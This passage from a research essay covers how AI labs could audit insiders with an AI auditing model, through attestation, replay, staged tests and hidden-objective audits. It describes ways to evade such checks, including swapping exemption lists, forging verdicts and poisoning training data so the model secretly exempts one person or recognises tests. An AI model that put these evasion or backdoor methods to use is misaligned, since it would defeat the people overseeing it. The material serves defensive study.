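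Control lies elsewhere in more recent Chinese systems. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the case of Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets in Zhejiang province. The province's anti-corruption body detained him in January 2025 after AI flagged possible misconduct in several public tenders. Investigators found that he had taken bribes from bidders and acted as a middleman in bribing members of the committees that chose the winners. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

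One investigator said that his agency could not look at every project and the data gave it leads to follow "step by step". National guidelines now call for AI to flag irregularities in tenders and supervise the decisions of review committees. In Zhejiang, the agency that received the lead had the power to investigate and no apparent stake in the tenders, which is probably a large part of why the alert led to a conviction. But the story comes from state television, which chose a success to broadcast, and it gives no false positive rate.

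Moving control upwards creates a different risk, because a body that audits everyone below it can ignore misconduct by its allies and pursue its rivals. An analysis published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a Chinese discipline commission that used the DeepSeek language model to find welfare payments to three dead people, and another case in which the model traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours. The analysis warns that such tools could also centralise power.

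As in these cases, an AI company's administrators may dislike being watched and may be able to switch the system off. A security chief with authority over them could keep the audit running, as a higher agency could in China. Neither case provides evidence about whether a company's leaders would let the system examine them, or how well AI can detect the theft of model weights.

### The agency behind Albania's AI minister

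Albania's government presented Diella, an AI system, as a virtual minister that would help make public procurement completely free of corruption. A criminal investigation into rigged tenders now centres on AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella. 24-ore's *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that a court decision names the agency's director and deputy director as accused of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Prosecutors allege that bribes included wine boxes filled with cash.

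Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία*, a Greek newspaper report, says the investigation covers 19 tenders worth about 59 million euros and that both women, who have since left their posts, deny the accusations. No court had convicted anyone involved when 24-ore published its summary. By November 2026, prosecutors were also investigating the country's former intelligence chief, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (2026).

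The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and the reports contain no evidence that anyone tampered with the system. The concern is who could have done so, because the agency that was to run Diella was also a large buyer of technology, and its staff could have had an interest in what the system overlooked. Erjon Curraj, a digital government expert interviewed by OCCRP, pointed out that even the most advanced AI depends on the people who build it, supply its data, maintain it and check its results.

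In the same case, Gerond Meçe, who owns a technology company, had filed complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. He said that in August 2025 men with a police siren on their car seized him, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect that the group behind the tender scheme organised the kidnapping. If they are right, the group considered a competitor's complaints dangerous enough to suppress by force, and an AI that the agency controlled would have been a poor replacement for those complaints.

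An AI company that builds its own auditing model is in a similar position to Albania's AKSHI, because the same organisation makes the auditor, operates it and employs the people it audits. That doesn't make misconduct likely. But Albania had prosecutors outside the agency who could seize documents and arrest people, and a company's internal audit has nothing comparable unless an outsider gets access.

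### Searching for leakers at OpenAI

A controller can use the same powers that protect a guilty person to target an innocent one. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who leaked information. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the system the text of any article that appears about the company's internal affairs. The system can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

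The security case for such a tool is serious. AI companies hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and someone who passes a document to a reporter could pass the next one to a spy. Without AI, investigators might read hundreds of people's messages to find the source of a leak. A system that searches first and shows them only the relevant files could intrude less on everyone else. It could also clear people quickly by showing that they never had access to the leaked document.

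But having access to a document is weak evidence of leaking it. Suppose 60 people could open a memo, 25 belonged to the channel where colleagues discussed it, and 8 were in both groups. If one of the 8 was the source, the other 7 are innocent, and the search gives no reason to suspect one more than another. The source might also be someone outside the 8 who heard about the memo from a colleague. A manager who already wanted to dismiss one of the 8 could present the result as if it identified that person.

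He could also choose which articles to investigate. Executives sometimes leak too, and a security team that investigated embarrassing stories but never flattering ones would find only certain kinds of leaker. Its accusations could be unfair even if every result was accurate.

The method would work equally well on a whistleblower. If an engineer told a reporter or a regulator that the company had skipped a safety test, and the details later appeared in an article, the system could match them to internal files. The text of the article doesn't show whether the disclosure was lawful or in the public interest. Daniel Berulis disclosed log entries and billing records from the National Labor Relations Board that only a small number of people could have seen, so such a search might have identified him quickly if he had stayed anonymous.

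A company can't exempt everyone who claims to be a whistleblower, since Sharp made that claim about a theft he had committed himself. It could require someone outside the security team, such as a lawyer who handles protected disclosures, to approve each search before it runs. It could also keep a record of the articles it chose not to investigate, so that an outside reviewer could see whether it used the searches selectively.

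Workplace auditing products raise the same concern. In Purview, an investigator who has received a tip can request a report on up to 90 days of a named employee's activity, even if no policy covers that person and no alert exists. Companies often learn of misconduct from tips, so the feature has a legitimate purpose, but it also lets an investigator start with a person and look for an offence. Purview replaces names with pseudonyms by default, which gives some protection against bias in ordinary triage. However, the customer can turn this off, and an investigator who requests a report by name already knows whose it is.

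### What employment law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, which probably includes an auditing model that scores administrators. Before using such a system, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Providers must design the system so that its overseers can remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. An amendment postponed these duties for workplace systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

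The EU's AI Act already bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a company could not use an auditing model to judge whether an engineer seemed nervous from his face or voice. The General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to serious decisions made by a computer alone, which would normally include dismissal.

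California has also focused on decisions made without real human involvement, and its legislators have tried to stop employers from relying on AI alone to fire people. Under state privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026, businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgement for decisions such as firing must give notice and explain the technology's use on request. They have until January 2027 to comply. A person's approval counts as human involvement only if that person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

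That test would exclude a manager who signs whatever the system recommends, which is useful because the radiologists deferred so strongly to wrong suggestions. But neither the European nor the Californian rules require the reviewer to be independent. The laboratory's manager could meet the test by understanding the alert, considering all the evidence and having full authority over the case, even if the manager had ordered the engineer to open the weights.

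## Proving which model ran, on which records and with which settings

A controller who secretly swaps the auditing model or changes its exemption list may also be able to alter the deployment records that would show the change. Outsiders can still detect it if the company has published fingerprints of what it approved and its machines produce evidence of what they ran.

### From a published fingerprint to a replay

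In the imagined laboratory, engineers start by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, called a commitment, of each part of the auditing system, so that anyone can detect a later change to it. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that the owner can also reveal chosen parts of the data later and prove that they match the commitment.

The laboratory needs one commitment for the weights, one for the program that runs them and one for the settings, including the exemption list. It should add a secret random number to the settings before hashing them. Otherwise, an insider who suspected that the list exempted one of the 40 administrators could hash all 40 possible lists and see which one matched.

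The laboratory publishes the three fingerprints as version 12 in an append-only list, built like its tamper-evident logs. Outsiders keep copies of the list's root.

To show that what is running matches the list, the laboratory uses attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The auditing model works inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's administrators cannot read or alter it. When the program starts, the hardware computes its hash, or fingerprint, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests machines on which the Intel processor and the NVIDIA graphics chips each produce a signed report. An outside evaluator can check the signatures and compare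 the fingerprints with version 12. She also sends a new random number for the hardware to include, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

The start-up statement may cover only the program, because machines often load the weights and settings afterwards. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a research design for proving how a model scored on a safety test. The program in that design hashes the model and test data it receives, adds the hashes to a signed statement, and publishes the statement in a log. The laboratory's program would do the same with its weights and settings, and would hash the settings again whenever someone reloads them.

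For each access record, the program then signs a line with these contents:

record number, H(record), H(verdict), the three fingerprints, random seed

The program creates the signing key inside the protected area, so the administrators never hold it. Each signed line ties one verdict to one record, one model and one set of settings. The lines are numbered, so a missing verdict leaves a gap in the sequence.

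The last step is replay, or running the committed model again on the committed records to check whether it produces the same alerts. The evaluator should pick a random sample of records after the laboratory has signed the day's lines. If the laboratory knew the sample beforehand, it could use the approved model for those records and a different one for the rest.

### A changed exemption list

On Tuesday morning, version 12 is running and its fingerprints match the public list. At 11:05, an administrator adds the backup account to the exemption list and reloads the settings. The program hashes the new file, and from verdict 3,412 onwards every signed line contains a settings fingerprint that isn't on the public list. The evaluator's software checks each line as it arrives, so she gets an alarm within seconds. She can't tell from the hash what he changed, but she knows that unapproved settings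 are in use and can ask to see the file.

The administrator could try something less obvious.

| What he does instead | What the evaluator can notice |
|---|---|
| Restarts the machine with an altered program that keeps signing the old settings fingerprint | The hardware's statement contains an unknown program fingerprint |
| Removes the backup account's records before the model reads them | The log contains more records than there are signed verdicts |
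| Publishes his exemption list as version 13 | A new version appears in the list, and everything matches it |
| Gets an attestation key and forges both the statement and the verdicts | The approved model gives different verdicts in a replay |

The administrator can defeat all the cryptography by publishing version 13 of the settings. The evaluator will catch him only if she asks why the settings changed and has the right to see the answer, so the power to approve a new version matters more than any of the keys.

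Her chance of catching forged verdicts depends on how many records she replays. Suppose he forges only the verdict on the theft and lets the approved model judge everything else. If she replays 400 of the 8,000 records, she has a 5 percent chance of including the forged one, no better than the human reviewer who could read 5 percent of the log. If he had instead used another model all day and it had changed 50 verdicts, she would have about a 92 percent chance of replaying at least one of those 50 records.

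But she has little reason to stop at 400. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of generating text with a modern model at a few dollars per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If each record and its verdict take 1,000 tokens, replaying the whole day would take 8 million tokens and cost a few tens of dollars. The main obstacle is getting the weights and the records.

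### Why an honest replay can give a different answer

A replay may not match exactly even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

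A language model does billions of additions, and their order, which affects rounding, depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. When two possible next words are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though the software always picked the word with the highest score.

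Their main method, Token-DiFR, keeps one early difference from spoiling the whole comparison. The evaluator gives the model the original text, including the recorded answer, and checks which token the model would have chosen next at each position. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the positions at once.

Many systems choose tokens partly at random, so the evaluator must use the same random seed as the original run. For each possible token i, the software adds a random number g_i, fixed by the seed, to the model's score ℓ_i:

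z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

T is the temperature, which sets how much the random numbers matter. The system writes the token with the highest z. The evaluator measures disagreement as the gap between the highest z in her replay and the z of the token on record:

gap = max(z) − z(recorded token)

If both runs chose the same token, the gap is zero. Suppose the recorded verdict was "clear", and her replay gives 7.29 for "clear" and 7.31 for "flag". The gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain, but a gap of 4 would need a different explanation.

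She first runs the approved model on several kinds of trusted machines to learn how large a gap rounding can cause. She then averages the gaps over many tokens and checks whether the average falls within the normal range. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to recognise a model with 4-bit weights, a common way to save memory, almost without error. Some subtler changes took up to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the standard check could not reliably detect a small change in temperature after the researchers allowed for differences between chips.

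Most of these tests checked for changes that affect all of a model's output. An exemption might affect only one verdict in 8,000, and an average would hide it. Token-DiFR also caps very large gaps, which helps it detect compressed models but would shrink the gap that most clearly indicates a reversed verdict. The evaluator should therefore also compare the verdicts one by one and investigate any that changed by more than rounding can explain.

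Karvonen and colleagues also tested a check that compares a model's internal values, and it detected the compressed model after only two tokens. Passing this check shows that the approved model could have processed the text, but not that it chose the words. An insider could write "clear" himself, run the text through the approved model and pass. Replay with a shared seed is much harder to fool, because the seed leaves few possible tokens at each position. *DiFR* notes that such replay may also help detect secret messages in a model's output, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses inference checks to detect the theft of weights.

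The laboratory may be able to avoid the statistics. Software can fix the order of the additions, so the same model gives identical results every time on the same type of machine. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, have adopted this approach, and lists auditing among the tasks that need repeatable results. The approach suits an auditing model well because the laboratory can choose the hardware and the workload is light. The evaluator then only has to check whether two files are the same.

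### What protected hardware costs

Running a model in a trusted execution environment slows it down, though measurements differ widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a performance loss of 4 to 8 percent on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that, on the same type of chip, two models generated 18 and 21 percent more text without the protection than with it. The paper recommends reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity.

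Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 30 to 40 percent on the newer B200 chips with standard software, and 1 to 3 percent after careful tuning. Much of the avoidable loss came from the encrypted channel that carries instructions to the graphics chip. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer, and bundling many instructions removed nearly all of that delay. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes.

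Schnabl and colleagues' prototype cost far more because it used ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. At 1.84 tokens a second, the prototype would take about five days to write 100-token verdicts on one day's 8,000 records. Speed is largely no longer a problem at the rates measured more recently, since even a 40 percent loss of speed would hardly matter for so small a workload.

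Physical access to the machine is a more serious concern. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) showed that such access can be enough to obtain a server's attestation keys, and Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. If the laboratory runs the auditing model in its own building, outsiders have to trust its data-centre staff. Running the model in another organisation's data centre would help, as long as the laboratory's administrators cannot enter it.

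### Zero-knowledge proofs and how the methods compare

A zero-knowledge proof would let the evaluator verify that a committed model produced a given verdict without trusting a chip maker or seeing the weights. The proof can also hide the record.

To make the proof, the laboratory writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and shows that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. For the matrix multiplications that make up most of the calculation, many systems use a procedure called sumcheck. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, each with a random challenge from the checker, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A false claim will almost certainly fail. For functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, the system lists all valid input-output pairs in a table, then proves that every pair it used is in the table.

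Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. A proof must account for every intermediate value, and it needs exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. Xia and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM needs about 13 minutes on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving the laboratory's 8,000 daily verdicts would occupy about 75 chips around the clock. A large AI company could spare them but would gain little, because one pass yields a single token, which is enough for "flag" or "clear" but not for a reason, and much larger models exist.

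Systems that prove whole written answers have mostly used far smaller models. Xia and colleagues list one that reportedly proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip. That speed would make proofs practical for auditing, but the figure comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer reviewed.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster but less thorough check. The company commits to all the intermediate values in a run, then reveals only a sample of them. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. Because the checker sees only the sample, a change that affects very few values could go undetected.

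| Method | What the evaluator must trust | Cost to the laboratory | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip makers and everyone who can physically reach the machine | Roughly 1 to 20 percent more computing, or up to 40 percent if badly tuned | Commercial hardware supports it |
| Statistical check against known weights | Her copy of the model and her estimate of normal rounding | At most a few tens of dollars a day, plus access to weights and records | Working public code, tested on models of up to 30 billion parameters |
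| Full replay with identical outputs | Her copy of the model and the software that fixes the order of additions | A similar amount, plus a matching machine | Common software supports it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that implements it | About 75 chips for one-word verdicts from a fairly small model | Mostly research prototypes |

For now, the laboratory would do best to attest every verdict and have an outsider replay as many as its secrecy rules allow. Replay could still expose a forger who obtained an attestation key.

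### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses a system with publicly logged software to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes fingerprints of all the software on these servers in an append-only log and promises to release the software itself within 90 days. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers attesting to logged software can read it. Outsiders can use the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to list the releases, check that the log is consistent and download the programs.

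The laboratory could copy this automatic refusal by having its servers encrypt access records so that only an approved version of the auditing model could read them. A substitute model would then have no records to judge, and the missing verdicts would reveal the swap.

Apple also left out emergency, or "break-glass", access. It argued that limits on such access are exceptionally difficult to enforce while someone is using it, so the servers have no remote login or debugging tools, even for outages. If the laboratory set up its auditing model this way, an engineer who needed to repair it would have to restart it from an approved version.

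Another of Apple's protections hides users' identities from the system that distributes their requests, so that an attacker who controls one server cannot direct a particular person's requests to it. The laboratory needs a similar protection, because otherwise an insider could send his own records to the one machine he had altered.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to protect users from its own staff, among others. The system deletes each request after answering it, so nobody could replay the request later, whereas an audit has to keep its records. Apple alone also decides which software its devices will accept. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company kept that power when it extended the system to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA and Intel hardware. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation that relies on at least two independent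 makers, and it keeps an append-only list of the hardware.

### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic has built a prototype that comes closer to what the laboratory needs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that the prototype runs on production inference and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic began the project because it thought sophisticated attackers might one day alter its models after training, to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. While developing the prototype, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one extremely rare and harmless fault.

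This is a company's brief account of its own work. It includes no error rates and does not explain how the check works or what share of production traffic it covers. The fault suggests that signing can catch accidental damage to a stream of tokens, but it is little evidence that signing would catch a deliberate swap by someone who controls the signing keys. Anthropic did not build the prototype to audit staff, although it could presumably run the same check on an auditing model. Anthropic dropped the project's earlier name, "provable inference", because it now thinks several methods could give high assurance.

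Checks like this would be useful even without an attacker. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the models from choosing their most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A similar bug in an auditing model could lower its recall without producing such obvious errors.

### Who still has to be trusted

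These methods prove that the approved model ran, but not that it is honest. If it is secretly loyal to one engineer, its fingerprint will still be correct, its attestation will still be valid, and a replay will reproduce the verdict that clears him. Detecting that loyalty requires testing the model's behavior. The checks will also pass if someone openly approved an unwise exemption, or if a theft is missing from the log and the model correctly reports that the log shows no theft.

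Attestation depends on chip makers' root keys, so a maker that signed false statements, whether by choice or under government pressure, could make any software look approved. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. If the evaluator required all the results to agree, a forger would have to compromise every maker involved, but someone who only wanted to read the secret data would need to compromise just one.

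The fingerprint identifies a compiled program but doesn't show what the program does. An outsider therefore also needs to build the program from source code that people have read and confirm that the fingerprints match. If only the laboratory can do this, everyone else has to trust whoever compiled the program.

The evaluator who replays verdicts needs both the weights and the access records, unlike someone who only holds a root. That access makes her worth bribing, so she becomes another auditor who has to be checked. The laboratory could choose an auditing model with public weights, so that she would need only the records, but an insider could then practise on his own copy until he found an excuse that it accepted. She could also run the replay on attested hardware that neither she nor the laboratory can open. She would choose the records and learn only which verdicts failed to match. The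 weights and records would stay secret, but she would again depend on the chip makers, whose statements the replay was meant to check.

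## Testing the auditing model for hidden exemptions

Suppose an engineer who helps train the laboratory's auditing model adds a few dozen examples to its training data. In each one, a session from his own account copies model weights, and the answer marked as correct is "clear". The security team tests the finished model, is satisfied with the results and publishes its fingerprint as version 14. Attestation and replay can't reveal the exemption, because it is part of the approved model. To find the exemption before he uses it, someone has to test how the model treats his sessions, or examine its weights and training data.

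### How a model comes to favour someone

A secretly loyal model serves a person or group called its principal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is an influential account of how such loyalty could arise. The report is about seizing power, so its main examples are military systems, but the same steps would work for an auditing model. Forethought thinks the most likely principal is an executive at a leading AI company, though it also mentions senior employees, government officials and foreign adversaries. An executive who had replaced human developers with AI systems could order those systems to insert the loyalty, and few people would be able to notice. Loyal models could then build the same loyalty into their successors.

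Auditors might miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI tools are weaker than the company's, or because the company doesn't let them see the model's internals and training data. In April 2025, Forethought thought that the deception people could then train into models was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. More recent experiments suggest that the first of these judgements was too optimistic.

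Planting a hidden exemption in an auditing model may also take very little tampering. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to give a safety classifier a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. The classifier lost so little of its robustness that adversarial testing could miss the change. Goldwasser and co-authors proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant some kinds of behaviour that nobody could feasibly find by inspecting the finished model.

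A model can also favour someone without anyone having planned it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to the research agenda, xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. An auditing model that has information about who runs the security team could plausibly judge that person's actions more leniently. A model may also clear misuse because it is misaligned, without being loyal to anyone.

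The people who test a model for secret loyalties may want it to be loyal to them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* makes this argument about the US government, where the agencies able to evaluate advanced models all belong to the executive branch. Those agencies have good reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the executive. The executive also awards contracts and export licences that AI companies need, so a company might shape a model to please it without being asked. The article offers no evidence that a company has built in a secret loyalty for this reason. But its point about access applies to any evaluator, because someone with enough access to clear a model may also be able to influence how it behaves. In the laboratory, the head of security might commission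 the tests and also be the person the model favours.

### Secretly staged violations

Economists have studied how to keep a human monitor honest when nobody else sees what he sees. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

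Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The paper then works out the payments for a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner usually asks Friday to work but sometimes secretly asks him to shirk. If μ is the share of occasions on which he asks Friday to work, Robinson's pay for a correct report is:

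1/μ if the owner asked Friday to work, and 1/(1 − μ) if he asked him to shirk

A wrong report earns nothing. Suppose the owner stages a violation one time in 20. Robinson then gets about 1.05 for correctly reporting work and 20 for correctly reporting shirking. If he checks every time, his average pay is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2. If he never checks and always reports work, his average pay is about 1, but he saves effort worth 1. The two choices are equally good for him, so slightly higher pay makes checking better. The reward for catching a staged violation has to increase as staged violations become rarer.

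This arrangement works only if Robinson cares about the money, the owner keeps his promise to pay, and Friday doesn't tell Robinson what the owner asked him to do. Rahman says the contract fails if Friday and Robinson collude. Robinson also must not decide when to stage a violation.

The contract also offers a way to end the chain of auditors. Rahman divides a monitor's departures from his duty into those that would change his reports in some situation and those that never would. The owner can discourage the first kind by staging a situation in which the report would change and paying the monitor for accuracy. The owner can ignore the second kind, because a monitor who always reports what he would have reported had he done his duty is still doing the job. An exemption for one administrator would change a report only when that administrator misbehaves, so a test can find the exemption only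 if the test involves him.

Organisations already run tests like these. Rahman cites the US Transportation Security Administration, which superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens, and police departments that dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

### What changes when the monitor is software

A planted test is a staged act of misuse, unknown to the people running the audit, that should raise an alert. In the laboratory, for example, an administrator's account might give a backup account access to a decoy file of weights.

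An auditing model doesn't earn wages or skip records to save effort, so Rahman's payments have no direct use. Planted tests can still measure whether the model cheats, even though they can't deter it from cheating. The laboratory can run many of these tests on copies of the model, and attestation can confirm that the deployed model has the same weights and settings as the copies.

Tests are harder to keep secret from a language model than from Bob. He can't tell stolen money from money that Ann took, but a language model may notice that a test record looks artificial. The research agenda lists this among the general problems with testing models, since a model that detects a test can behave well until it ends. Tests on copies should therefore use records that closely resemble real ones, and the laboratory should also plant some tests in the live system.

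If the evaluator runs a live test by asking an administrator to stage a theft from his own account, he knows it is a test. If his exemption depends on a code word in the stated reason for access, he can leave the word out so that the model catches him and the test misses the exemption. The evaluator could instead send the model a fabricated session in his name without telling him, but she would need permission to insert false records into the model's input. That permission is dangerous, and its use should be recorded in a log the administrator doesn't control.

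Collusion with an auditing model happens through training rather than office friendships. The engineer who trains the model can teach it to recognise tests, for instance by training it to always flag access to the decoy file. Whoever trains the model should therefore not know what the tests contain.

Rahman's contract still suits the analysts who read the alerts, because they are people who can get tired or take bribes. Live tests would also make their work less hopeless. In the earlier example with 292 false alerts a year, about one alert in 585 was real. If the laboratory ran 440 live tests a year and the model caught a quarter of them, analysts would see 110 more alerts that they ought to escalate. Such alerts would then make up more than a quarter of the total, and the laboratory would soon catch an analyst who dismissed everything.

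### How many tests it takes to find an exemption

A missed test is weak evidence of an exemption when the model misses most thefts anyway. If honest recall is r, the chance that a model without an exemption misses n independent tests in a row is:

(1 − r)^n

If recall is 25 percent, close to Facade's result on staged attackers, the probability of eleven misses in a row is 0.75^11, or about 4 percent. Testing each of the 40 administrators eleven times takes 440 tests. If recall is 80 percent, two tests per administrator give the same assurance.

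| Honest recall | Tests per administrator | Chance of missing all of them without an exemption | Tests for 40 administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 4.2% | 440 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 200 |
| 80% | 2 | 4.0% | 80 |

A better detector is also much easier to check, because it needs fewer tests. The laboratory would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model, since retraining could introduce an exemption. With a new version every month, the 440 tests needed at 25 percent recall come to about 21 per working day, compared with about four at 80 percent recall.

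If the model misses all eleven tests for an administrator, the evaluator should run more tests before anyone makes an accusation. With 40 administrators and a 4 percent chance of this happening for each, a model without exemptions will probably miss every test for one or two of them. If the evaluator gives those administrators eleven more tests each, the chance that such a model misses all 22 for a given person is about 0.2 percent. The tests also need to differ from one another. A model that can't recognise slow copying will miss it no matter who does it, so repeating that test adds almost no evidence of an exemption.

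Testing staff at random would waste most of the tests. If the company has 2,000 employees and runs 440 random tests, the chance that any test involves the exempt engineer is only 20 percent. Even if one did, a single miss would not prove an exemption, because a model with 25 percent recall misses three quarters of tests anyway.

Even if the evaluator tests only administrators, she has to keep a separate count for each one, because exempting one person barely changes the average. In 440 tests, eleven for each administrator, a model with no exemptions should catch about 110, and a model that exempts one person should catch about 107. Chance alone typically moves the total by about nine.

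The laboratory can also use its ordinary false alerts to look for exemptions, with little extra work. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, each administrator causes about two false alerts a day. Someone who has caused none for several weeks either does unusually predictable work or has a broad exemption, and the evaluator can find out which. A careful insider would evade this check by having the model ignore only the theft itself.

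The evaluator can do better on a copy of the model by choosing staged thefts that the model usually catches and changing only the name. If the model flags a session under 39 names and clears it under the fortieth, she has a strong lead after very few tests. The 39 names are what the research agenda calls matched controls, and they show how the model treats people without an exemption. She should also swap the job title, team and account number, because the exemption may depend on any of these.

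*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that the existence of a specific principal gives defenders a starting point. This is especially useful here, because the evaluator can list every administrator. Finding the conditions under which the model favours one of them is harder. Testing 40 names in 100 situations, 20 times each, would take 80,000 runs. That is ten times the number of records in a full day's replay, so it would cost a few hundred dollars. But the test could still miss an exemption that depends on an odd phrase in the stated reason for access, because that phrase might not appear in any of the runs.

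### Audits that look for hidden objectives

Auditors can also question or examine the model to find out what its trainers taught it, instead of staging thefts. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only query the model failed.

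The experiment had only four teams, so it can't show how much the extra access helped, and the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. Still, an evaluator who can only question the laboratory's model should not expect to do as well as one who can read its training data.

*AuditBench* makes such tests repeatable by using an AI investigator instead of human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. The investigator could chat with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with chat alone and 58 percent with the best tool. On the hardest group of models to audit, its average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent.

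Allowing ten guesses is lenient, because a real auditor has no answer key to show which one is right. She would have to investigate all ten, and some might be accusations against innocent administrators.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles an exemption. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. But with a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator an idea to test.

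The laboratory could try something similar by having its auditing model write imaginary access records and looking for names that appear too often. It shouldn't rely on this test, because no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most effectively to hide their behaviour.

Researchers have also tried to make models report what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its own behaviours. Adding these weights to the *AuditBench* models raised the investigator's success rate to 59 percent. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 percent for their own tool, so the improvement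 may be very small.

On a replica of the model with the hidden scoring objective, the method revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviours, compared with 2 when the model answered without it, but it never revealed the aim that connected them. The laboratory might similarly learn that its model ignores certain file copies without learning whom this is meant to protect.

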